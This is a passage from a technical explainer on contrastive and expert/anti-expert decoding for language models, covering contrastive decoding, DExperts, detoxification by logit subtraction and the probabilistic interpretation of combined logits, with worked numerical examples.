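Later researchers applied the method to instruction-tuned models, which respond to prompts more reliably. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) uses a "reverse prompt" that calls for harmful answers, on models such as Alpaca-7B. Hand-written reverse prompts outperformed random or empty ones in most cases. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists reverse prompts among the usual ways to obtain the logits to subtract. Other researchers restored the missing expert. *PromptCD* (2026) contrasts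 a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. In *STEER-Away*, Trache (2026) likewise drew both an expert and an anti-expert from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the pair preserved the model's general knowledge better than the anti-expert alone, as the DExperts results would suggest.

The prompt also defines the attribute, and its effect on the model may differ from what the user intended. Pei and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias by steering OPT-6.7B away from the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." They measured bias as the distance between the probability of a female pronoun and 0.5, averaged over 40 occupations. This distance fell from 0.201 to 0.157, while FUDGE, with only 792 training examples, had no effect. But female pronouns became more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations, whatever the stereotype. The probability rose from 0.11 to 0.22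 for carpenters, which reduced the bias, and from 0.70 to 0.75 for hairdressers, which increased it. The average improved mainly because male pronouns had been more likely for most occupations in the base model. Subtracting the prefix appears to have made female pronouns more likely overall, rather than making the text less stereotyped.

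## Subtracting a weaker model to improve quality: contrastive decoding

Subtraction can also improve text in general, with no particular attribute to remove. An early use was in chatbots, which in 2015 tended to answer almost any message with "I don't know". That reply fits any message, so a model trained on conversations gives it a high probability. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, looked instead for the reply T to a message S with the highest value of

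log P(T | S) − λ log P(T)

P(T) is the probability of the reply when the model hasn't seen the message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of one in 100 with or without the message, while "At the station, by six" has one in 1,000 with it and one in 100,000 without it. When λ is 1, the first reply scores 0 and the second scores log 100, or 4.6. With this λ, the score is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which measures how much more likely the message makes the reply.

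Subtracting log P(T) also rewards bad grammar, because grammatical sentences are more probable than ungrammatical ones even without a message. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising only the first words of each reply, which largely determine whether it will be a stock phrase.

### A large model minus a small one

Contrastive decoding subtracts a smaller model's scores from a larger model's. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that large language models loop, drift off topic and write dull text, and that small ones do so more often. When both models favour a repeated phrase, the small one usually favours it more strongly, so subtracting its scores should penalise the phrase.

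Let P be the next-token distribution of the large model and Q that of the small one, the amateur. A candidate token v after the text s gets the score

score(v) = log P(v | s) − log Q(v | s)

Only tokens that satisfy a plausibility constraint may compete:

P(v | s) ≥ h × (the highest probability that P gives to any token)

Li and colleagues set h to 0.1 throughout, so a token is considered only if the large model gives it at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

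In the paper's example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii as a birthplace, and the large model tends to repeat them. The best continuation is the year, "1961", which has a probability of only 0.10. In the table, that figure and both figures for "NetMessage" come from the paper, and the rest are invented.

| Next token | Large model | Amateur | Score | Plausible at h = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
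| Hawaii | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.2 | yes |
| Honolulu | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.2 | yes |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.3 | yes |
| NetMessage | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.5 | no |

"NetMessage" is a fragment of computer code that makes no sense here. Both models give it a very low probability, but the large model's is about 37,500 times the amateur's, so it has by far the highest score. The constraint removes it because the large model's probability for it is below the cut-off of 0.04, a tenth of the probability of "Hawaii". Among the remaining tokens, "1961" has the highest score.

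The opposite failure is rejecting a token that is obviously right. GPT-2 splits the word "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and almost any token with a higher probability under the expert than under the amateur would beat it. The constraint prevents this by removing all the other tokens, which together hold only 0.01, well below the cut-off of 0.099. In general, with h at 0.1, the top token is the only one left whenever its probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the difference between the two models then has no effect.

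### Temperature, context and search

The amateur is the smallest model in the same family, such as GPT-2 Small for GPT-2 XL. Users can also adjust its temperature τ. A high τ makes the amateur's distribution nearly uniform, so subtracting it has almost no effect and the method becomes ordinary search for the most probable text. A low τ exaggerates the probabilities of the amateur's most probable tokens, so the method penalises them more. Li and colleagues used a τ of 1 for Meta's OPT models and 0.5 for GPT-2. Apart from a constant, a τ of 0.5 doubles the amateur's log-probabilities, so in the GPT-2 experiments they had twice the weight of the large model's.

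They also gave the amateur only the last token of the prompt. The amateur then can't predict words that depend on the rest of the prompt, so those words score higher. This is the mutual-information idea again. If the large model were also used as the amateur, the method would reduce to the chatbot objective with λ = 1.

Contrastive decoding then applies beam search to these scores, keeping five partial texts at a time. Beam search on plain probabilities would favour text that repeats itself in a loop. On Wikipedia passages, Li and colleagues found that looping text had an average log-probability per token of −0.79, compared with −3.20 for the human original. The contrastive score was higher for the human text, at 0.62 against 0.21 for the loops, but ordinary sampled text scored nearly as high, at 0.59.

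The score can also be read as a classifier score. If one of the two models is picked with equal probability and a text is sampled from it, the probability that the text came from the large model is P / (P + Q), which rises with P/Q. Contrastive decoding therefore looks for the text that is easiest to recognise as having come from the large model. GeDi computes the same kind of class probability, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "large" and "small".

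### DExperts at high strength

The version of DExperts without a separate expert samples from softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻), where z are the base model's logits and z⁻ are the anti-expert's. Dividing the combined logits by α gives (1 + 1/α)z − z⁻ and doesn't change which token ranks first. As α grows, this approaches z − z⁻, which ranks tokens the same way as log P − log Q. So when α is large enough, DExperts and contrastive decoding rank the same token first, provided the amateur is the anti-expert, both methods use the same set of plausible tokens, and τ is 1.

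The example shows the change. These are the probabilities under the DExperts formula if the four tokens are the only candidates and nothing truncates the list:

| α | Hawaii | Honolulu | 1961 | NetMessage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

"1961" becomes the highest-scoring token at an α of about 0.55. It would stay there at any higher α if the constraint removed the nonsense token "NetMessage", which otherwise overtakes it at about 2.1. At a moderate α, the large model's own probabilities still count enough in the score to keep nonsense tokens from winning. The original contrastive rule scores tokens only by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, so it depends completely on the constraint to exclude nonsense.

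*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) later adopted the DExperts form, with the large model as both base and expert. It kept the plausibility constraint and wrote the strength as β. Most later work follows this paper, so "contrastive decoding" now often means this milder version.

### Results on news, Wikipedia and stories

Li and colleagues gave each model the first 32 words of a passage and had it write 256 tokens. They scored the output on three automatic measures, each with a maximum of 1:

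- **Diversity** multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token runs, so loops push it towards 0.
- **MAUVE** compares a whole collection of machine texts with a collection of human ones and is high when the two have similar distributions.
- **Coherence** is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the continuation, as a sign of whether the text stays on topic.

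The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia passages. Typical sampling is another truncation rule. Contrastive search is unrelated to contrastive decoding and penalises repetition in a single model's output.

| Decoding rule | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
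| Typical sampling | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive search | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Contrastive decoding had the highest MAUVE and coherence here and on news and stories, with both GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B. Its diversity was usually a little lower than nucleus sampling's, most clearly on GPT-2 XL's stories (0.83 against 0.94).

A larger model alone would not have achieved this. GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 XL, but with sampling its coherence was 0.57, compared with 0.56 for GPT-2 XL. When GPT-3 always chose the most probable text, 40 per cent of its four-token runs were repeats.

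About 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who had passed a qualifying round, then compared pairs of texts. On average across the six combinations of model and subject, they preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. They preferred contrastive decoding for coherence in every combination, but for the fluency of GPT-2 XL's stories they preferred nucleus sampling, by 49 per cent to 40.

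### Which parts do the work

The constraint is necessary. Without it, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01 and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. Diversity reached its maximum of 1.0 because the output consisted of tokens like "NetMessage" and did not repeat.

The amateur works best when it is much weaker than the main model but makes similar mistakes. Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text, and using an amateur larger than the main model also gave poor results. The best pairing within each model family was the largest model with the smallest. Using a trigram model, which predicts each token from only the previous two, as the amateur reduced MAUVE to 0.73. Its mistakes are so unlike those of a large neural model that subtracting them doesn't remove the large model's faults.

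Hiding the prompt from the amateur accounts for much of the gain in measured coherence. When the amateur saw the whole prompt, coherence on Wikipedia fell from 0.69 to 0.60, only slightly above the 0.57 of nucleus sampling. On news and stories, too, more than half of the gain over nucleus sampling disappeared. By this measure, hiding the prompt, which is the old mutual-information trick, contributed more than the difference in size. The workers saw little difference, though, and found the standard version more coherent in 42 per cent of comparisons and the version with the full prompt in 40 per cent.

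Li and colleagues also tried sampling from the contrastive scores instead of searching for the highest-scoring text. MAUVE dropped from 0.92 to 0.85, and diversity dropped from 0.89 to 0.81, even though randomness normally reduces repetition. Here, the top-scoring token is often the one that avoids repetition, so drawing another at random can bring the repetition back. The workers preferred the texts found by search, but by modest margins.

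Contrastive decoding failed on summarisation. With a small summarisation model as the amateur, it produced summaries that overlapped less with the reference summaries than those from ordinary beam search. The method helps only where the text the weaker model scores highest is bad. In summarisation, as in translation, beam search already works well and the small model also scores good summaries highly, so subtracting its scores penalises correct content.

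### Human raters against MAUVE

Within weeks, *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared the two methods directly and reversed part of the ranking. Contrastive search needs only one model. From the few most probable tokens, it picks the one that best balances probability against a penalty for resembling earlier tokens, as measured by the model's internal vectors. For 150 prompts from the same three collections, four native speakers read a GPT-2 XL text from each method and judged which was more likely to have been written by a human.

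| Subject | Raters preferring contrastive search | Raters preferring contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | MAUVE, contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Stories | 67.0% | 32.0% | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Human raters preferred contrastive search by about two to one, although contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE every time. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE doesn't reflect human preferences.

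Their examples suggest why. One text generated by contrastive decoding begins as an account of a platoon in Korea and ends by repeating the word "company" many times. Subtracting the amateur should have prevented this, but once a loop has started, the small model may be no more confident in it than the large one, and then the subtraction no longer penalizes the repetition. MAUVE would largely miss such endings, because Su and Xu, following the original experiment, computed it on only the first 128 of the 256 tokens. It also compares collections of texts, so a few very bad ones needn't lower the score much.

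The reversal also calls for caution, partly because Su is one of the inventors of contrastive search. Contrastive search did much better on the automatic coherence measure, which is the text's average log-probability under another language model. Like perplexity, this measure favours looping text, and greedy decoding scored best on it. The human preferences are harder to dismiss, since the raters saw the texts in random order and agreed across all three subjects. These preferences don't contradict the finding that people prefer contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling, but they show that a single model with a penalty on repetition can do better still.

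### Arithmetic problems

A text-quality method might seem irrelevant to questions with one right answer, and the failure on summaries pointed the same way. But O'Brien and Lewis found large gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Meta's LLaMA base models with a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding:

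| Large model | β = 0 (no subtraction) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| 30 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| 65 billion | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

The largest model gained almost seven points with about 3 per cent more computation. But when the subtraction strength β was set to 1, the same model did worse than with no subtraction. The original contrastive rule corresponds to an infinite β, so it would probably have done badly here.

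On plain arithmetic problems, the largest model's accuracy fell slightly, from 58.4 to 57.6 per cent, so better calculation does not explain the improvement. O'Brien and Lewis found that the subtraction reduced copying from the question. Such copying adds nothing to the solution, and small models presumably do it more. They also read 100 solutions produced with the subtraction and 100 without, and counted fewer missing steps and misunderstandings with it but more arithmetic errors. Each count differed by only two to four solutions, too few to establish much.

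On other tasks, contrastive decoding helped less or lowered accuracy. It did not improve results on MATH, a much harder set of problems on which the large model did nearly as badly as the small one. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent. On GSM8K, contrastive decoding did not consistently help when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

The choice of amateur mattered, as it had for text quality. Using a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model as the amateur lowered the 65-billion-parameter model's score to 49.9 per cent, while using a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the smaller model's training raised it to 57.0 per cent. The amateur therefore doesn't have to be small, as long as it is worse in the relevant respect.

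O'Brien and Lewis also tested a prompted amateur, as in PREADD. They ran the large model a second time with incorrect worked solutions as examples and subtracted those scores. This raised accuracy only from 51.0 to 52.0 per cent. The incorrect examples had not weakened the model enough, since it still solved 41.3 per cent of the problems when given them.

### Contrast as a guess about a larger model

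One explanation of these gains is that the subtraction removes the small model's faults. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offered another, that comparing the two models shows how a token's logit changes with model size. If the logit is higher in the large model than in the small one, it would probably be higher still in an even larger model.

The milder formula makes this easy to see. It can be rewritten as

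(1 + β)z − βz⁻ = z + β(z − z⁻)

which starts from the large model's logits and continues in the direction that leads from the small model to the large one. Suppose that every token's logit changes by a fixed amount each time the model's size doubles. The result is then exactly the logits of a hypothetical model with size

N × (N / n)^β

where N and n are the sizes of the large model and the amateur. For 65 and 1.5 billion parameters and a β of 0.5, this is a model of about 430 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues proved the result in a different notation, dividing the amateur's logits by a temperature T. Their T equals 1 + 1/β, and the overall scale of their logits differs.

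This account explains why a smaller amateur works better and why both models should come from the same family. A smaller amateur makes the trend easier to judge because the two models differ more in size. If the models came from different families, the difference between them would reflect their training data as well as their size. For example, if the amateur mentioned Biden more often than the large model did, the formula would push the text towards Trump.

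It doesn't explain the original experiments, however, because the theorem requires the temperature T to be above 1. The OPT experiments used 1, where the hypothetical model becomes infinitely large, and the GPT-2 experiments used 0.5. Strict linearity also can't hold as models keep growing, because an infinitely large model would then give all its probability to the token whose logit rises fastest, even where several continuations are equally good.

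That flaw produces what Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, a question's clues point to bees, and both models predict that answer, but only the large model also treats "Invertebrates" as plausible. Suppose both models give "Bees" a probability of 0.50, while the large model gives "Invertebrates" 0.06 and the amateur gives it 0.001. The original rule chooses "Invertebrates", whose ratio is 60 compared with 1 for "Bees", although many invertebrates can't fly. The constraint doesn't exclude "Invertebrates", because 0.06 is above the cut-off of 0.05. This is the "unicorn" problem in a case where the large model is confident but not certain. "Bees" would narrowly win with a β of 0.5 but lose with a β of 1.

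Their remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off. They ran a family of models of increasing size, estimated the value each token's probability approaches as size increases, and fine-tuned the amateur so that subtracting its logits gives roughly that value. The extra models are needed only during training. The table gives the perplexity of the correct answer on three tests, using Pythia models and the best temperature for each method. It covers only questions whose correct answer was among the large model's 20 most likely tokens.

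| Method | LAMBADA | CommonsenseQA | QASC, with relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 2.26 | 8.38 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 2.24 | 6.18 | 5.69 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 2.13 | 5.88 | 5.02 |
| Pythia 12B | 2.19 | 8.14 | 4.78 |

The curve helped most on LAMBADA and on QASC with facts, where the answer is often obvious and plain contrastive decoding barely helped. On CommonsenseQA, both methods beat a real model nearly twice the size on perplexity by a suspiciously wide margin. Accuracy rose only from 65.8 to 67.1 per cent with contrastive decoding and to 68.5 with the curve, so part of the drop in perplexity may come from a less overconfident distribution rather than better knowledge.

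### How much of the gain comes from the constraint

The constraint can improve results even without subtraction, because it stops the model from sampling unlikely tokens. If contrastive decoding outperforms plain sampling, some of the improvement may therefore come from truncation rather than from subtracting the amateur.

This objection arose in work on models that describe images, where researchers use contrastive decoding to stop the model from mentioning objects that aren't in the image. One popular version, VCD, subtracts the scores the model produces when given a distorted copy of the image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the constraint turns sampling into a nearly greedy search, and that greedy search does better on the yes-or-no questions in the usual test anyway. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026)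 tested the constraint alone by sampling with it but without the subtraction, and found that higher thresholds made the answers more like those of greedy decoding.

An earlier experiment in *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) fits this criticism. With plain sampling, the image model LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3 on a measure of invented objects in its captions, where lower is better. VCD reduced the score to 48.0, but without the constraint it was 51.9, no better than plain sampling. But the paper's own contrastive method scored 45.0 with the constraint and 46.5 without it, so some contrasts evidently help on their own.

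The objection doesn't apply to the GSM8K results in the table above. They used greedy decoding, and the constraint never removes the top token, so alone it would have changed nothing. O'Brien and Lewis also tested the constraint alone when sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer, and found no benefit. The constraint can't explain the original text-quality results either, because ordinary beam search already favours the tokens it keeps and still produces loops. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) used models of about 100 million parameters to write training text for other models, with an early checkpoint as the amateur. Contrastive decoding outperformed the constraint alone there too.

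### Finding an amateur

Contrastive decoding needs a second model with the same vocabulary and the right weaknesses, and many model families don't include one. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) notes this difficulty and reports that instruction-tuned models depend less on the decoding method than base models do, which leaves contrastive decoding less room to improve their output.

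Several later methods make the weak model from the strong one. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes Distillation Contrastive Decoding, which does this by randomly switching off parts of the strong model or storing its weights at lower precision. Others contrast versions of a model from two stages of training. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses the instruction-trained version as the strong model and the base version as the weak one.

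### Back to toxicity

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive decoding to clean toxic training data. They rewrote hateful texts in harmless language with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, subtracting the 0.5-billion version, which they had fine-tuned on the hateful texts. The smaller model is an anti-expert in the terms of DExperts. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models on the rewritten texts, so these models need no second model to generate text.

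They found the usual constraint too blunt for rewriting, because it discarded tokens that the new sentence needed to preserve the meaning. Their version, soft contrastive decoding, leaves most of the vocabulary alone. At each step it does the following:

1. It measures how far apart the two models' next-token distributions are and converts the distance into a number α between 0 and 1.
2. It ranks the tokens that the toxic model favours more than the rewriting model does.
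3. It selects the highest-ranked tokens, taking more of them when α is larger.
4. It lowers the logit of each selected token by α times the absolute value of its logit under the toxic model.

This protects harmless tokens much as self-debiasing does. The last step is odd, however, because it bases a penalty on the absolute values of the logits. Only the differences between logits affect a model's probabilities, so the penalty depends partly on an arbitrary offset.

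Shao and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with the classifier Detoxify, so the figures aren't comparable with those from Perspective API. For GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning lowered the toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18, while DExperts lowered it only to 0.48. On statements about disability, a subject the rewritten texts didn't cover, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

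Much of this came from the subtraction. Training on rewrites from a model that was only instructed to remove the toxicity gave a toxicity probability of 0.48. Adding soft contrastive decoding, at the same temperature and with one rewrite per text, lowered it to 0.26. The full system also generated rewrites at several temperatures and kept the one that best balanced low toxicity with faithful meaning, which lowered it to 0.18.

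GPT-2 XL's output became less varied, with Dist-3 falling from 0.46 to 0.22, and its perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5. Some of the reduction in toxicity may simply come from the model having learned to write a narrower range of sentences. The benefit of subtraction also depended on the rewriting model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, subtraction had almost no effect on toxicity and slightly reduced text quality.

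## What distribution the combined logits sample from

The methods described so far add or subtract log-probabilities, rescale the result and draw a token. For a single token, each formula gives the distribution that best balances closeness to some models against distance from others. The distribution over whole texts is harder to describe, because steps that are each optimal for one token can together produce a different mix of texts from the one the user wanted.

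### One token: the weighted sum of divergences

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over all tokens v.

It is zero only when the two are equal, and it grows large when P often uses tokens to which Q gives almost no probability. Dekoninck and colleagues asked which P minimises a weighted sum of such divergences from several models Q₁, Q₂ and so on, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A positive weight pulls P towards a model and a negative weight pushes it away. Writing Λ for the sum of the weights, the answer is

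P*(v) ∝ exp((λ₁ log Q₁(v) + λ₂ log Q₂(v) + …) / Λ)

The proof takes a few lines. Each divergence is the average of log P(v) − log Qᵢ(v) over tokens drawn from P. Adding them up with their weights and collecting terms gives

Σ λᵢ D(P‖Qᵢ) = Λ × (D(P‖P*) − log Z),

where Z is the number that rescales P* to total 1. Z doesn't depend on P, so if Λ is positive, the sum is smallest when D(P‖P*) is zero, which means that P equals P*. If Λ were negative, the same expression would call for the distribution furthest from P*, which is of no use to anyone. The theorem also requires every model to give every token some probability.

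In DExperts, the base model has weight 1, the expert has weight α, and the anti-expert has weight −α. These weights sum to 1 for any α, so dividing by Λ changes nothing and P* is exactly softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

The original contrastive decoding score has weights of 1 for the large model and −1 for the amateur, which sum to 0. The terms in log P(v) then cancel, leaving only the average of the amateur's log-probability minus the large model's. Putting all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of large-model to amateur probability minimises that average, so the objective gives no distribution to sample from. This fits the finding that searching for the highest contrastive score worked better than sampling from it.

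The order of the two distributions in the divergence determines whether the result is one of Hinton's products or a mixture. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising the weighted sum of D(Qᵢ‖P) instead of D(P‖Qᵢ), with positive weights, gives a mixture, which is the average of the models' probabilities.

The theorem doesn't determine which weights to choose or give users a reason to minimise this sum. A second interpretation of the same formula gives α a more familiar meaning.

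### The log-ratio as a reward

Training on human feedback usually rewards a model for good text and penalises it for moving away from the original model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, r(x) the reward for that text, and β the price of each nat of KL divergence. The trained model π should maximise

average of r(x) over texts from π − β × D(π‖π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best π is

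π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that uses the same argument as above in different notation. The objective equals a constant minus β × D(π‖π*), so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

If the whole text is a single token v, and the reward is the log of the ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities, log(P⁺(v) / P⁻(v)), then the exponential becomes that ratio raised to the power 1/β. This gives the DExperts formula with α = 1/β. When α is 2, each nat of divergence from the base model offsets half a unit of reward.

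The earlier prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" had base probabilities of 0.50 for "her", 0.30 for "his" and 0.20 for "the", and ratios of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.5. Taking the logs of these ratios gives rewards of −0.69, 0.69 and 0.41.

| Rule for the next token | Average reward | KL divergence from the base model | Reward minus half the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
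| DExperts, α = 2 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Always "his" | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.09 |

Always choosing "his" earns the most reward, but the penalty for straying from the base model outweighs the gain. Without the penalty, it would be the best rule. A model trained only to maximise reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Raising α lowers the penalty and moves DExperts towards this collapse.

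If r(x) is the log of the probability that x is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π*(x) is π₀(x) times that probability, rescaled to sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, this is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues use this to separate choosing a target distribution from drawing samples that follow it, and either step can go wrong on its own. Their x is a whole text, but DExperts chooses one token at a time and optimises each choice as if the text ended there.

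### A tree with four texts

A very small example is enough to bring out both problems. The base model first writes A or B, each with probability 0.5. The next token ends the text and makes it either safe or unsafe. After A, the ending is safe with probability 0.1, and after B with probability 0.9. There are four possible texts:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, safe ending | 0.05 |
| A, unsafe ending | 0.45 |
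| B, safe ending | 0.45 |
| B, unsafe ending | 0.05 |

Suppose the user wants only safe texts from the base model. They could generate texts and discard the unsafe ones. Half of all texts are safe, and one in ten of those begins with A (0.05 out of 0.50), so the right probability for A is 0.1.

A rule that scores only the current token can't account for this. Neither A nor B is itself unsafe, so the rule gives them the same score and leaves A's probability at 0.5. At the second token, it blocks the unsafe ending. Every text is then safe, but half begin with A, five times the correct share.

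An exact prefix predictor gives the probability that each beginning will lead to a safe text. FUDGE trains its classifier to estimate this probability, and GeDi's class probabilities would equal it if the guide were perfect and GeDi left out the length normalisation and the exponent. Multiplying the base probabilities by the predictions gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the correct probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9.

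For DExperts, suppose the expert exactly matches the distribution of the base model's safe texts and the anti-expert exactly matches that of its unsafe ones. The expert gives A a probability of 0.1 and the anti-expert gives it 0.9, so the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is 1/9 for A and 9 for B. With α at 1, the weights are 0.5 / 9 = 0.056 for A and 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for B. A's probability is then about 0.012, roughly an eighth of the correct value of 0.1.

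The ideal expert used alone would have given 0.1, but anyone who had such an expert wouldn't need the arithmetic. With real experts, the division also cancels the style they share with the anti-expert. The tree shows the effect the division has even when there is no shared style to cancel.

### Odds instead of probability

The overshoot has a simple algebraic cause. Let p be the probability that the text will have the attribute, given the text so far, and let p(v) be that probability once token v is added. Bayes' rule gives the two ideal models' next-token probabilities:

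P⁺(v) = P(v) × p(v) / p

P⁻(v) = P(v) × (1 − p(v)) / (1 − p)

Dividing the expert's probability by the anti-expert's cancels the base probability P(v):

P⁺(v) / P⁻(v) = [p(v) / (1 − p(v))] / [p / (1 − p)]

The right-hand side is the factor by which adding v changes the odds of the attribute. Conditioning on the attribute multiplies P(v) by p(v) / p, the factor by which adding v changes the attribute's probability. So with α at 1, DExperts multiplies P(v) by this correct factor and by a second one, (1 − p) / (1 − p(v)), which comes from dividing by the anti-expert.

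The second factor hardly matters if 1 − p(v) is nearly the same for every candidate token. That is so when the attribute is rare whatever comes next, because 1 − p(v) is then always close to 1. It matters most when the attribute is common. The table compares two tokens at a time and gives the advantage that each rule gives the better one:

| Chance of the attribute after each token | Advantage by probability | Advantage by odds | α at which the two match |
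|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 9.00 | 81 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 1.10 | 11 | 0.04 |

Steering towards an unusual topic resembles the top row, where the ratio comes close to true conditioning. Detoxification resembles the bottom row, because most continuations of harmless prompts are already non-toxic. If one word has a 1 per cent risk of leading to toxic text and another has a 10 per cent risk, conditioning on non-toxic text multiplies the odds of the safer word relative to the other by only 1.1. DExperts with ideal experts would multiply those odds by 11 at an α of 1, and by 121 at the α of 2 that Liu and colleagues used.

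No single α fixes this, because the value that matches conditioning varies between pairs of tokens. Real experts are also far from ideal and may only weakly penalize a word that an ideal pair would rule out. An α of 2 therefore doesn't mean "twice as strong as conditioning" in a real system, and a large α can be a sensible way to compensate for weak experts. But α has no natural value and has to be chosen by trial and error.

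Conditioning on a common attribute also changes the base model's distribution much less than most detoxification methods do. The conditioned distribution diverges from the base model's by −log p, where p is the probability that a continuation of the prompt has the attribute. If 97 per cent of continuations are non-toxic, conditioning on non-toxicity removes the other 3 per cent and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, for a divergence of 0.03 nats over the entire text.

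### Rescaling at every step

The rule that checked only the current token failed for a different reason. Its target distribution excluded exactly the unsafe texts, as intended, but the rule sampled from that distribution poorly.

Let w(v | s) be the weight of token v after the text so far, s, before rescaling, and let Z(s) be the sum of these weights over the vocabulary. A token-by-token sampler divides by Z(s) at every step, so the probability of a complete text is the product of its weights divided by the product of the Z(s) along the way. To sample texts with probability proportional to the product of their weights, we would instead divide that product once, by a constant that is the same for all texts. The two distributions match only if the product of the Z(s) is the same for every text.

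In the tree, blocking the unsafe ending leaves a total weight of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The lower total after A is evidence that A was a poor start. Rescaling sets both totals to 1, which removes this evidence.

An exact prefix predictor avoids the problem. After rescaling, each step multiplies the base probability by p(v) / p. The numerator at one step is the denominator at the next, so over a whole text everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator. The text is therefore sampled with its base probability times the probability that the finished text has the attribute, divided by a constant. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) give the general condition in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Step-by-step sampling is exact if each partial text's score is the average score of the finished texts that the base model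 would make of it. They note that computing this average exactly is usually infeasible.

Raising the predictor to a power breaks the cancellation. With an exponent ω of 2, the weights for A and B become 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.81, so A again gets a probability of about 0.012. Yang and Klein noted that such scaling departs from the Bayesian factorisation, and they did not use it in their couplet experiment.

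Step-by-step rescaling also accounts for the overshoot in DExperts, as a small change to the tree makes clear. Suppose the people who label the training texts get one in 100 wrong, so that the anti-expert gives safe endings a little probability and no ratio is infinite. Sampling token by token with α at 1 gives A a probability of 0.014. Now multiply the ratios over each whole text first and rescale only once:

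| First token | Odds of "safe" after it | Odds after a safe ending | Factor from the first token | Factor from the ending | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 99 | 0.12 | 820 | 99 |
| B | 8.3 | 99 | 8.3 | 12 | 99 |

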